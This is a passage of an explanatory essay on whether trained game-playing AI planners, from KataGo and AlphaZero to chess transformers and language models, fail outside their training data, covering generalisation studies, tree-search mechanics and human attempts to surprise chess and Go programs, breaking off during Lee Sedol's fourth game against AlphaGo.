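# Are AI planners limited to the scenarios they were trained on, and can novel strategies defeat them?

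## What would it mean for an AI planner to be limited to its training?

A planner is a system that chooses actions by considering their consequences. Chess and Go programs are the most studied examples, but a language model that reasons in writing before it acts is also a planner. The strongest planners of the past decade owe much of their skill to training, which adjusts millions of internal numbers until the planner's choices do well on a large stock of past cases, rather than relying on rules of thumb written by people. Many people argue that a machine that learned from past cases cannot anticipate a strategy outside its experience, so human originality or mere unpredictability can always defeat it.

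The argument deserves its strongest form. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, lay the foundation in one line: "what is not in the data will not be in the model". They compare AI to a DJ, who can remix recordings with great skill but from whose turntables grunge would never have come, and Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, reach a similar verdict on command in war. To get from there to "people can always beat it", the argument needs four steps:

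1. A trained planner acts well only in situations close to those of its training.
2. People can produce strategies that lead far away from those situations.
3. Such strategies beat the planner.
4. They go on beating it after people have started to use them.

Each step can fail while the others hold. A planner might act well in situations far from its training. People might be less original than they think, since a move that seems wild to a human player may be common in a collection of a hundred million games. A strategy may also be unusual because it is bad. A chess player who moves the king to the middle of the board in the opening soon reaches positions that are rare in recorded games, but usually gets checkmated. And a trick that wins once may stop winning when the planner's developers add it to the training. If only that last step fails, surprise still works once, which is enough in some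 settings.

### The parts of a trained planner

KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human, is a convenient example. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes how it works. KataGo is built around a neural network with two main outputs. One is a *policy*, which gives each possible action in a situation a probability. On an empty Go board, KataGo's policy puts most of the probability on points near the corners. The other is a *value estimate*, a guess at how well a situation will turn out, such as a 70 percent chance that White will win from some middle-game position.

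*Search* runs on top of the network and examines possible continuations before the program acts. KataGo tries a move, a reply and an answer to the reply, and it mostly explores lines that have looked good so far, that the policy rates highly, or that it has hardly examined yet. Go programmers measure search in visits, the number of positions examined per move. On the turns used as training data, KataGo examined up to 600 positions early in training and up to 1,000 later.

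KataGo learned through *self-play*, training in which a system learns from games against copies of itself. It started from random moves, used no human games, and played 4.2 million games in 19 days. Training pulled the policy towards the moves that search had favoured and the value estimate towards the game's actual result, so each new version of the network guided the search better than the last.

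A system's *training distribution* is the range of situations it met in training and how often it met them. For KataGo, it consists of positions from games between copies of the program, played on several board sizes and under several variants of the rules, both of which Wu varied at random. A situation is *out of distribution* when its probability under the training distribution is zero or close to it. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes an example, a single Go problem on which modern programs all failed. The board and the rules are ordinary, but games between strong programs presumably almost never produce anything like it. KataGo's developer responded with a week of self-play on that problem.

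A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts step by step through tools and receives the results. It might play chess by sending a move to a chess server, reading the board that comes back and writing out its reasoning before the next move. Its training distribution is much harder to describe than KataGo's because it includes an enormous amount of text and usually much practice at tasks.

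### Three kinds of novelty

Something a planner has never seen can be a *new situation* (an unseen state of a known task), *new rules* (a change in how the task works), or a *new opponent strategy* (an unseen way for an adversary to play). A planner can cope with one of these and fail at another, as the example of a single chess network shows.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network to copy the move that Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine, preferred in each of about 525 million positions. The network receives a board and outputs a move without searching ahead. Before training, the researchers removed every board where one side had more pieces of a type than it starts with (three white queens, say) or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such boards can arise in real games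 when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, but the network never saw one in training.

The network did almost as well on puzzles of the kind removed from its training. It found the whole solution to 54.7 percent of 1,000 such puzzles, compared with 58.8 percent of ordinary ones.

The network did much worse under new rules. In Horde, a chess variant, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. At standard chess the network had come third of six in a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, taking 61 percent of the points. At Horde, against weakened versions of a related engine, it came last with 15 percent. What it had learned about how pieces move carried over well enough, since about 96 percent of its moves were still legal, but what it had learned to aim for did not. It won 76 of 250 games as Black but only 31 as White, perhaps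 because capturing pieces, a sound habit in standard chess, is how Black wins at Horde.

Horde also looks nothing like ordinary chess, so the network's poor result there cannot be attributed to the changed aim alone. Chess960, which shuffles the starting places of the pieces but keeps the aim, helps separate the two effects. There the network fell to fifth of six, with 36 percent of the points. Its performance therefore dropped much more with an unfamiliar start that shapes a whole game than with an unfamiliar puzzle, and it dropped further in Horde. On Lichess, a public chess site, the fall was much smaller, from ranking above 48.5 percent of players in fast standard games to ranking above 42.9 percent in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that the shuffle hurts human opponents too, because they also rely on remembered openings. An argument for using surprise against a machine therefore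 has to show that novelty hurts the machine more than its opponent.

The experiment exposed a weakness that an opponent with a new strategy could use, though it did not include such an opponent. In chess a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. The network receives only the current board, so it cannot tell that a repetition is coming. It drew 41 percent of its fastest standard games on Lichess, compared with 5 percent of its games in the tournament. A player in a lost position who knew about the flaw could steer for repetition. This would not require any unusual positions, so skill with three queens would not protect the network. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows the same gap between handling unfamiliar positions and resisting an opponent who exploits a flaw. Its attacks targeted KataGo, a Go program that meets unfamiliar positions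 in every game it wins.

### Has the planner seen the positions it plays?

The blunter claim that a trained system can handle only what it has seen is false if taken literally. Go has far too many legal positions for a program to see them all in training, so a trained Go program has to handle positions it has never seen. *The Number of Legal Go Positions* (Tromp, 2016) counts them exactly for a full-sized board, and the total is about 2.08 × 10^170.

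By the autumn of 2026, volunteers had contributed about 5.4 billion training positions from 106 million games to KataGo's public run, the largest public record of a Go program's training. That is about one in every 4 × 10^160 legal Go positions. The figure leaves out positions that the program passed through without recording. But even on the generous assumption that every game lasted 300 moves and search examined 1,000 new positions at each move, KataGo would have met fewer than one in 10^156 legal positions. If it could play only positions it had met, it could not play Go past the opening.

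Most legal positions would never arise in a sensible game, so their number exaggerates how often a program meets something new. It is better to count positions from real games, as Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) did for chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They trained a network to play without search, using roughly 530 million boards from ten million Lichess games. Only 14.7 percent of the boards in games from the following month were also in the training set, and most of those came from the first few moves. In a separate set of 10,000 chess puzzles, the overlap was 1.33 percent. The network completely solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, and recall could account for little more than one percentage point of that score.

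(The network of Mészáros and colleagues did worse on ordinary puzzles, probably in large part because it learned only the best move in each position, where the earlier one learned a value for every legal move. When Ruoss and colleagues made the same change in a small version of their own network, its score on puzzles fell from 83.3 to 65.7 percent.)

These results rule out memorisation, but not a more careful version of the first step. The fresh games came from the same website one month later, and most of their boards were new but drawn from much the same distribution as the training boards. A defender of the claim can reply that the planner handles situations similar to its training and fails on less similar ones. Ruoss and colleagues could not rule out that opponents would find weaknesses through extensive repeated play, since their network always gives the same answer to the same board.

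### What counts as near?

The natural way to make "near" precise is to separate interpolation, filling in between known cases, from extrapolation, going beyond them. If size is the only measurement, a model trained on houses of 50 to 200 square metres interpolates at 120 and extrapolates at 400. For cases described by many numbers, the standard generalisation uses the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A new case counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and extrapolation if it falls outside.

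*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that under this definition practically everything is extrapolation. The argument starts from a theorem Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about N training points and one new point, all drawn uniformly at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that the new point lies inside the hull of the others goes to one if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is smaller. The threshold is about 1,100 points at d = 30, about 11 trillion at d = 100, and about 6 × 10^51 at d = 361, which is one number for each point of a Go board.

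Real data do not fill a ball evenly, and Balestriero and colleagues tested whether interpolation might be possible because the data vary in only a few ways, or because a network first translates them into a compact internal description. Data that vary in only one way, along a bent curve, still need exponentially many samples for interpolation if the curve twists through many dimensions. To test internal descriptions, they took random subsets of the 512 numbers with which a trained image network describes a picture. With 10 of the numbers, 90 percent of new pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fell inside the hull of a million training pictures. The share dropped to 26 percent with 20 numbers and 1 percent with 30.

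*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when new cases come from the same source as the old ones, and *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) later extended the exponential requirement to other distributions. By contrast, *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) uses the convex hull to distinguish interpolation from extrapolation, but notes that the computation becomes useless when there are more dimensions than samples.

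Go shows the problem with using the hull. Suppose each point on the board is recorded as 1 for a black stone, −1 for a white one and 0 if empty. Because no entry exceeds 1, an average of training positions can equal 1 at a point only if every position in the average has a black stone there, and the same reasoning applies to −1 and white stones. So a position with a hundred stones lies inside the hull only if the training set contains positions with all of those hundred stones in place. Adding one harmless stone in a far corner of a training position will almost certainly put it outside the hull, even though any Go player would consider the two positions very similar.

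So the hull is the wrong measure for this argument. When Stadelmann and colleagues describe AI as "cleverly interpolating", they mean something looser than this geometry, so the theorem does not refute them. It does show that a system will not necessarily fail on a case just because the case lies outside the training data. But it does not show that networks perform well no matter how far a case is from their training data. When Mészáros and colleagues also built boards with up to 15 white knights and two to four rooks, the network's move matched Stockfish's first choice only 2 percent of the time, though 90 percent of its moves were legal.

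*Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions* suggests that a network's predictions tend to drift towards a constant as its inputs become less like its training data. That constant is often close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. For a planner, this would mean that value estimates for unfamiliar situations drift towards the same number. Such estimates may do less harm than wildly wrong ones, but they give search no basis for choosing between options.

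In practice, the cleanest way to decide whether a case is far from training is to remove a whole class of situations from the training data and test on it, as the chess experiment did. The probability of a single position doesn't help, because nearly every middle-game position in Go has a probability close to zero.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

People sometimes use a mathematical argument in place of these measurements. In the 1990s David Wolpert, first alone and later with William Macready, proved a family of results called the no-free-lunch theorems. In the version that applies to learning, every learning method has the same expected accuracy on situations outside its training set, averaged over all possible ways of assigning outcomes to situations, with each given equal weight.

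Suppose a learner has seen a million Go positions, each labelled "win" or "loss", and has to judge one more. Among all the conceivable labellings that agree with the million, the new position is a win in exactly half. Whatever the learner answers, it is right in half of these labellings, so studying the million positions helps it do no better than a coin flip.

This result depends on giving every labelling equal weight. In nearly all of those labellings, the outcome is unrelated to the position, so a player who is a hundred points ahead is as likely to lose as to win. The rules of Go, however, tie outcomes to features that recur from one position to the next. A method whose assumptions fit those regularities will do better than a coin flip on positions it has never seen, as the puzzle results show for chess. The theorems establish that a learner needs such assumptions to generalize beyond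 its data, but not that good ones are unavailable.

These assumptions are usually called inductive bias, and Stadelmann and colleagues accept that all learning, including human learning, is futile without it. That is hard to reconcile with their slogan, because it means that a model contains more than its data. KataGo's network applies the same pattern detectors all over the board, so after learning a shape in one corner, it can recognize it in the others. The rules of Go are also built in rather than learned from the data, so the search can work out the legal continuations of any position, familiar or not.

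If the theorems did rule out success beyond past cases, they would rule it out for people too. Generals who reason from earlier campaigns also face situations they haven't seen, and averaged over all conceivable wars, their results would be no better than chance. The theorems do leave one worry open, because their average doesn't account for an opponent who chooses the new situations. Such an opponent may look for positions where the planner's assumptions, sound enough in ordinary play, are wrong.

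## How does a planner act in a situation it has never met?

Most game-playing programs search before they move, and the built-in rules let them search from any position. An opponent who steers the game into a position that the program's network misjudges can therefore still lose. The standard design is that of AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained by self-play in 2017 to play chess, shogi and Go at a superhuman level. KataGo uses a refined version of this design.

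### One move, step by step

When it is AlphaZero's turn, the program builds a tree of possible continuations, beginning with the position on the board and adding one position at a time. Each addition takes four steps, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names as follows:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows moves that are already in the tree, choosing among them by a formula, until it arrives at a position it has not examined.
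2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree, and the policy gives each legal move there a probability.
3. Evaluation: the value estimate rates the new position, for example at 0.62 if the side to move can expect 62 percent of the points.
4. Backup: the program goes back up the path and updates the average value of every move along it, reversing the number at each turn because what is good for one side is bad for the other.

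Each round of these steps is one visit. AlphaZero used 800 visits per move in its training games. After the last visit, the program plays the move it has visited most often, which may differ from the one the policy rated highest at the start.

The selection formula decides where the visits go. In every position along the path, the program picks the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

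where

- Q is the average value that search has found for the move so far, from the viewpoint of the side to move, with 0 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win;
- P is the prior, the probability that the policy gave the move before any search;
- N is the number of visits that all the moves in this position have had between them;
- n is the number of visits that this particular move has had;
- c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration against that of value.

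Q is higher for moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves that the policy rates highly or that the search has rarely visited. A move's bonus shrinks each time the program visits that move and grows slowly while it visits others. Because √N has no upper limit, the program eventually visits every move with a prior above zero. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) notes that searches of this family converge on the value of perfect play in two-player zero-sum games. That result holds in the limit of endless searching, but a real program has only seconds to search.

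### How long a surprise stays hidden

Say the program is considering a rook move and has to work out how the opponent could answer. The policy gives one natural reply a prior of 0.60, and search has found a Q of 0.55 for it, from the opponent's side. There is also an odd-looking queen sacrifice with a prior of 0.0001. The program has not examined it and gives it a starting Q of 0.50. Let c be 1.5. If nearly all the visits so far went to the natural reply, n is close to N for that reply and zero for the sacrifice, so the two scores are roughly

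natural reply: 0.55 + 0.9 / √N

sacrifice: 0.50 + 0.00015 × √N

After 10,000 visits, the natural reply still scores higher than the sacrifice, 0.559 to 0.515. The scores become equal when √N is about 350, so the program first examines the sacrifice after about 123,000 visits. It would never examine it with the 800 visits of a training game. On the hardware that Schrittwieser and colleagues used, 800 visits took about a tenth of a second, so 123,000 would take around 15 seconds. The real wait would be longer, because N counts only the visits to the position after the rook move, and the program also has to search other moves.

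The prior matters enormously, as the same calculation with other priors shows.

| Prior of the surprising reply | Visits before the first look |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 90 |
| 0.001 | about 2,100 |
| 0.0001 | about 123,000 |
| 0.00001 | about 11 million |

The program therefore anticipates a reply that would astonish a human spectator if the policy gives that reply even a 1% chance. It can overlook a move only if the policy gives that move almost no chance.

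The number of visits before the search first tries the sacrifice also depends on the starting value of Q. Schrittwieser and colleagues start every unexamined move at a Q of 0, as if it were a forced loss, but they also let c grow with the number of visits, from a base of 1.25. Their c alone would bring the first look at the sacrifice forward from 123,000 visits to about 51,000. Adding their starting value would push it back to about 1.1 million, ignoring a rescaling of Q that they also apply. The 123,000 figure illustrates the mechanism and is not a measurement of any particular program.

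After one visit, the sacrifice's Q is the value estimate for the position it leads to. If that estimate is 0.90 for the opponent, the sacrifice immediately overtakes the natural reply, and search keeps returning to it. The rook move's average then falls slowly, because it still includes the 123,000 visits in which the move looked fine. Another 123,000 visits would bring the average about halfway to its new level, but a second candidate that was nearly as good as the rook move will overtake it well before that.

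If the value estimate wrongly rates the position after the sacrifice at 0.30 for the opponent, as if it were an ordinary blunder, the search examines the sacrifice a second time only after about 11 million visits. This delay is far longer than the one caused by the low prior. Search corrects the mistake only if it reaches positions that the network judges properly, or the end of the game, where AlphaZero uses the true result instead of an estimate. It will soon do so if the sacrifice forces checkmate in three moves, but may not if the benefit appears forty moves later.

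Search can therefore find a good move that the policy rated as unlikely, but it needs enough visits and an accurate value estimate for the positions that follow. The best-known move that a program failed to predict is Lee Sedol's 78th in his fourth game against AlphaGo in 2016. Weak players have also beaten strong Go programs by using ring-shaped groups of stones to exploit a faulty value estimate.

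### What search adds in practice

In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues compared chess programs with and without search. They used Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91 percent. AlphaZero reached 1777 when it played its policy's first choice, 1992 when it compared the value estimates of all positions one move ahead, and 2470 when it searched with 400 visits per move. With that search, it would score about 98 percent against its policy alone. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design, rose from 2292 with the policy alone to 2858 with 400 visits per move.

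Those games began from standard openings. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) also tested boards that no training game is likely to contain. It used 500 positions made by placing both kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares, 500 reached by playing ten random moves for each side from the normal start, and 500 from well-known openings. The experiment was mainly about language models, but Leela also played every position, with two seconds per move. By Stockfish's evaluation, Leela lost an average of 0.04 to 0.54 pawns per move, depending on the kind of position. The higher figure is presumably for the random boards. That is a real decline, but part of it probably comes from the boards themselves, where the kings are exposed and one mistake can be very damaging.

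There is also some evidence that deeper search can correct errors in evaluation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of Stockfish. In the first, Méndez and colleagues gave the engine more than 40,000 positions along with transformed versions whose evaluations should match, such as the same position with the colours swapped. They found discrepancies for every kind of transformation they tried. In the second, Martin and colleagues reproduced the discrepancies and then let Stockfish search deeper. The engine became much more consistent, and for each position the discrepancies vanished beyond a certain depth. Stockfish uses a different search method from AlphaZero, but with either method, a planner whose evaluations are unreliable can still choose a sound move if it searches far enough.

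### What the network does on its own

Mészáros and colleagues studied how a chess network handles unfamiliar positions without search. The network is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 270 million parameters. It reads the board as a line of 77 characters and gives a probability to each of 1,968 conceivable moves, legal or not. Its training left out boards with surplus pieces or same-coloured bishops, about 2.5 million of some 528 million. The researchers tested it on ordinary boards, on the kinds left out of training, and on boards that no standard game can produce.

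| Kind of board | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
| Surplus pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
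| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 49.9% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The column of legal moves shows that the network followed the rules at least 90% of the time on every kind of board, although nobody had given it the rules. On the unseen puzzles it made four illegal moves in a thousand. All four involved a pinned piece, which may not move because it shields its own king. The network handled the other 338 pins in that set correctly.

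Agreement with Stockfish's first choice is harder to interpret, because it measures good play only in positions with one good move. Lichess selects puzzles with only one good move, which is why the network's agreement rate is high on puzzles, whether or not it saw them in training. At the start of a game, many moves are about equally good. A player who opens with the queen's pawn when Stockfish would have chosen the king's pawn scores zero for that move, even though it isn't a mistake.

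In the shuffled starting positions of Chess960, White has at most 20 legal first moves, since only pawns and knights can move. Without the one-square pawn moves, which both the network and Stockfish rarely choose, about 12 remain. Picking at random among those 12 would match Stockfish's first choice about 8 percent of the time and land in its top three about 25 percent of the time. The network managed 23 and 52 percent, so it was clearly not guessing. Its moves were also in Stockfish's top ten 89 percent of the time, but this is much weaker evidence because random picks from the 12 would be there about 83 percent of the time.

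In 959 Chess960 positions, the network's first move was to advance the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares 695 times. Stockfish did so 267 times and spread its other choices over most of the remaining pawns, depending on where the pieces stood. The network seems to have gone wrong by carrying over habits from ordinary openings without adjusting them much to the new arrangement.

The 2 percent on the most extreme boards may also look worse than it is. Black has only a king against at least two rooks and three knights, so nearly any sensible move keeps White winning, and agreement with Stockfish depends largely on finding the quickest checkmate. The same may be true of many boards with three queens. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network could not adapt to the extreme boards. They may be right, but counting how many it went on to win would have given stronger evidence.

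Whole games avoid the problem because the result depends on all the moves, not on agreement with an engine. In the tournaments against weakened versions of Stockfish, the network did much worse at Chess960 than at standard chess. It struggled in the middlegames that follow unusual starting positions. The loss of memorised first moves can't be the main reason, since the network did not play the opening in either tournament. The standard games began from published openings, and in the Chess960 games full-strength Stockfish made the first ten moves for both sides. The second-weakest version of Stockfish scored 34 percent at standard chess and 39 percent at Chess960, where it finished ahead of the network. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffling the starting position affects Stockfish less because it searches for the best move in the same way from any position.

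The network's Lichess ratings were similar in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571), but they are hard to compare because Lichess rates each variant separately, each rating rests on only 100 games, and the opponents were very different. The opponents' average rating was 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960, and humans were the opponents in 14 percent of the standard games and 57 percent of the Chess960 games. The network lost 35 percent of its standard games and 63 percent of its Chess960 games. In Horde, its rating of 1178 was higher than those of only 8.4 percent of players, which is consistent with its poor tournament result.

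An earlier test had found a larger drop in playing strength. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues tested a small 9-million-parameter network without search on Lichess. It reached 2054 Elo in standard chess against opponents that were nearly all programs, and 1539 in Chess960. They concluded that the shift to Chess960 was too large for their models to handle, although they tried only the smallest one. Nobody in either study tested the same network on Chess960 with and without search, which would be the cleanest way to measure how much of the loss search recovers.

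### When the rules are learned too

AlphaZero can search a position it has never met because its programmers supplied the rules. Most real-world situations have no written rules, so DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned a substitute for them. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a network with three parts. The first turns the current board or screen into a hidden state, which is a long list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third produces a policy and a value estimate from each hidden state. MuZero then searches much as AlphaZero does, but through a tree of hidden states instead of boards.

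The hidden states need not correspond to anything on the board. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that MuZero is never trained to predict what it will see next. It is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies, in this case for five steps ahead. The network therefore doesn't have to model irrelevant detail, such as the background of a video game, but it also learns only what mattered for choosing actions in its training situations.

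Planning with a learned model, MuZero matched AlphaZero, which had the true rules, at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. MuZero's playing strength at Go kept rising when the researchers let it search for up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training, and it kept pace with AlphaZero as search time grew. On 57 Atari video games, where MuZero set a new record at the time, extra search helped much less. Performance levelled off at about 100 visits and then slipped slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues presume that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go. If they are right, the benefit of more search depends on the model's accuracy, because searching longer doesn't correct the model's errors.

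None of these tests took MuZero far from its training, but its design shows where it could fail. MuZero is given the legal moves only for the current position. When it searches future positions, nothing blocks illegal moves, so it relies on its network having learned to give them almost no probability. The search can also continue past checkmate, and the network must have learned that nothing changes after the game ends. It learned both from training games, so in an unfamiliar position MuZero could plan around impossible moves or miss that the game is over. AlphaZero can't be wrong about which moves are legal, though it can still misjudge an unfamiliar position.

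Another limitation is that the model is deterministic, as *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) notes. It predicts a single next state for each imagined action, so it cannot represent uncertainty about what an action will do. Its forecast is therefore as definite in an unfamiliar situation as in a familiar one.

### Planners that reason in writing

A language model that reasons before it acts can do something similar in words. It may write down a few candidate moves, work out the likely reply to each, judge the results and choose one. The written reasoning then serves as the search tree, but everything in it, including the position of the pieces and the legal moves, comes from the same network. A mistake in any of it can spoil the plan, even if the model reasons carefully from there.

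Misreading the board is one such mistake. Hu and colleagues asked six language models from 2025 to evaluate chess positions without pawns, then rotated each board by 180 degrees and asked again. Without pawns, the direction of play makes no difference, so the two evaluations should match. The best model's evaluations were within three pawns' worth of each other for only 10.6 percent of the 500 pairs. Together, the six models declined to evaluate original positions 355 times and rotated ones 1,367 times. In most of the refusals after rotation, they called the board illegal, and in 818 cases they wrongly claimed that one side had more than one king. Five of the six models ran without step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment mostly shows how the networks perform without it.

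Pleiss and colleagues tested how much reasoning helps. They gave their 1,500 positions to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, once with minimal and once with moderate reasoning. In the table, an illegal move counts as a loss of ten pawns.

| GPT-5 | Well-known openings | After random moves | Pieces on random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, minimal reasoning | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
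| Legal moves, moderate reasoning | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Average loss in pawns, minimal reasoning | 0.6 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| Average loss in pawns, moderate reasoning | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.9 |

With moderate reasoning, the model wrote about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per random board, five times as many as for a familiar opening, but still played far worse on the random boards than Leela did in two seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, both at their lowest reasoning settings, showed the same pattern as GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Gemini's share of illegal moves rose from 0.2 percent in the openings to 51.6 percent on the random boards, and Claude's rose from 2.2 to 72.0 percent. A length limit cut off many of Claude's answers, but its share of illegal moves was still 54.3 percent when those answers were excluded.

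Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that written reasoning mainly amplifies what a model has memorised. They point out that the loss on random boards was 16 times the loss in openings with minimal reasoning and 25 times with moderate reasoning. But that ratio grew because the loss in openings shrank to almost nothing. Reasoning reduced the loss in pawns most on the random boards, where it also raised the share of legal moves from about a third to almost nine tenths. A system that could only retrieve memorised positions would gain little from reasoning longer about boards nobody has ever played.

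The illegal moves also came mostly from mishandling check, rather than from unfamiliarity in general. Random placement left the side to move in check on 54 percent of boards, compared with 0.4 percent of the openings. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made an illegal move on 21.9 percent of the boards where it was in check and on only 0.9 percent of the others. So it nearly always followed the rules on a strange board unless its king was under attack. An opponent could exploit this failure to apply a rule it knows, but practice or a simple legality test might remove it.

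*LLM CHESS* (2025) had more than 50 language models play chess and likewise found that their strong reasoning in other fields did not fully carry over to the game. One remedy is to give the model the parts of AlphaZero that written reasoning lacks. Hu and colleagues cite work by Schultz and colleagues, who combined a language model with tree search. The combination played better at ordinary chess, where it reached grandmaster level, and at Chess960, Connect Four and the board game Hex.

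## What happened when people tried to surprise game-playing machines?

Long before neural networks played chess at a high level, players looked for positions that programs judged badly. Most programs of the 1980s and 1990s did not learn from past games. They examined a vast number of continuations to a limited depth, then scored the final positions with a hand-written formula that weighed factors such as material, king safety and pawn structure. A program that searches ten moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, cannot detect a threat that takes fifteen to carry out, a limitation known as the horizon effect.

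### Anti-computer chess

*Anti-computer tactics* exploited the limit on how far ahead a program could search. The player kept the position closed, with locked pawns and most pieces still on the board, and built up an advantage too slowly for the search to detect. Exchanging pieces would have helped the program, because it could search further ahead when there were fewer possible replies. Short traps, which often catch people, almost never worked, because this kind of search handles short forced sequences best.

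Surprising chess programs worked for years. David Levy, an International Master who specialised in such play, bet in 1968 that no program would beat him within ten years. He won the deciding match in 1978 by 3½ to 1½, and in 1984 he beat the reigning computer champion 4–0. In 1989 he lost 4–0 to a program called Deep Thought. The Aegon tournaments in The Hague pitted a team of people against a team of programs. The people's share of the points fell from 58 percent in 1992 to 50 percent in 1994 and 49.5 percent in 1997, even though masters and grandmasters had joined the local players and anti-computer specialists who made up the early teams.

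In 1997, Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, tried to surprise IBM's Deep Blue with unusual openings. Chess programs carry an opening book, a stored list of prepared moves, and Kasparov expected Deep Blue to play poorly once it had to work out the opening for itself. He began the third game with the rare Mieses Opening, moving his queen's pawn a single square, and he chose similarly offbeat openings in other games. He drew the third game and lost the match 3½–2½, having beaten an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 the year before.

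Kasparov's odd openings took Deep Blue out of its opening book, but its search, which examined 200 million positions per second, did not depend on it. Kasparov gave up more than the machine did, because he usually played sharp, well-prepared openings. "While I was playing anti-computer chess I was also playing anti-Kasparov chess," he wrote. He also knew little about his opponent, because IBM didn't show him Deep Blue's recent games, while its team could study hundreds of his. The rules also let the programmers repair weaknesses between games.

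His successor, Vladimir Kramnik, got much better terms against Deep Fritz in 2002. The programmers froze the code before the match and gave Kramnik a copy to practise on for several months. He won the second and third games with patient anti-computer play, which exploited a weakness well known to specialists. In the sixth, already in a good position, he sacrificed a piece for an attack, his most imaginative idea of the match. Fritz found the defence and Kramnik resigned, although later analysis suggested that he could still have drawn. The match ended 4–4.

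In November 2005 Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz, which is still the last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions. A year later Kramnik played a newer version, Deep Fritz, and steered the first five games into slow positions that suited an anti-computer strategy. He drew four and lost the other by overlooking a checkmate in one move. Needing a win in the last game, he attacked and lost. Even with a sound anti-computer strategy, a player had to avoid gross errors for hours, and that became harder as the programs improved.

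Nobody has staged a major match on even terms since. The programs improved not only by searching further ahead but also by getting better at judging positions and choosing which lines to examine, which removed much of the weakness that the slow approach relied on. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament with a grandmaster-level performance while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second, one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's speed.

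The inventor of Arimaa tried changing the game instead of the strategy. Prompted by Kasparov's defeat, he designed it to defeat the search methods used in chess. A player makes up to four steps per turn, so the number of possible turns is very large, and few pieces leave the board, so programs cannot rely on stored endgames. People stayed ahead of programs for about a decade longer than in chess. In 2015 a program by David Wu, who later developed KataGo, won the prize offered for beating the best human players. The new rules gave people a temporary advantage over programs built for the old ones, but programmers could study the new rules too.

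### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo was a harder test of the claim about training, because it had learned its skill. DeepMind first trained its network to predict the moves of strong amateurs, using about 30 million positions from 160,000 games, and then had it play against itself. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles and was famous for unconventional play. Lee predicted that he would win by a landslide.

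Lee tried to surprise the program from the start. His fourth stone in the first game, move 7, was strange and seemed designed to test AlphaGo's opening. The commentator David Ormerod judged it a mistake and called AlphaGo's reply "accurate and efficient". Lee lost that game and the next two. In the third he provoked a complicated ko, a fight in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone. Some observers had suspected that AlphaGo could not handle such fights, but it played a move elsewhere during the fight and won the game.

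The most famous surprise of the first three games was AlphaGo's move 37 in the second. It placed a stone diagonally against one of Lee's on the fifth line from the edge, a move that most professionals would not have considered. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000. The program had first learned from human games, but its search and its training against itself favoured the move anyway. Lee took unusually long to answer. Commentators admired his reply and thought that the lead changed hands several times afterwards, so the move alone did not win the game.

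Lee changed his approach in the fourth game. He repeated the first eleven moves of the second game, took territory along the edges, and let AlphaGo build up influence in the centre. Then he invaded the centre. He planned to decide the game in one large fight rather than through many small gains, which AlphaGo was so good at collecting. By move 77, commentators thought he was losing.

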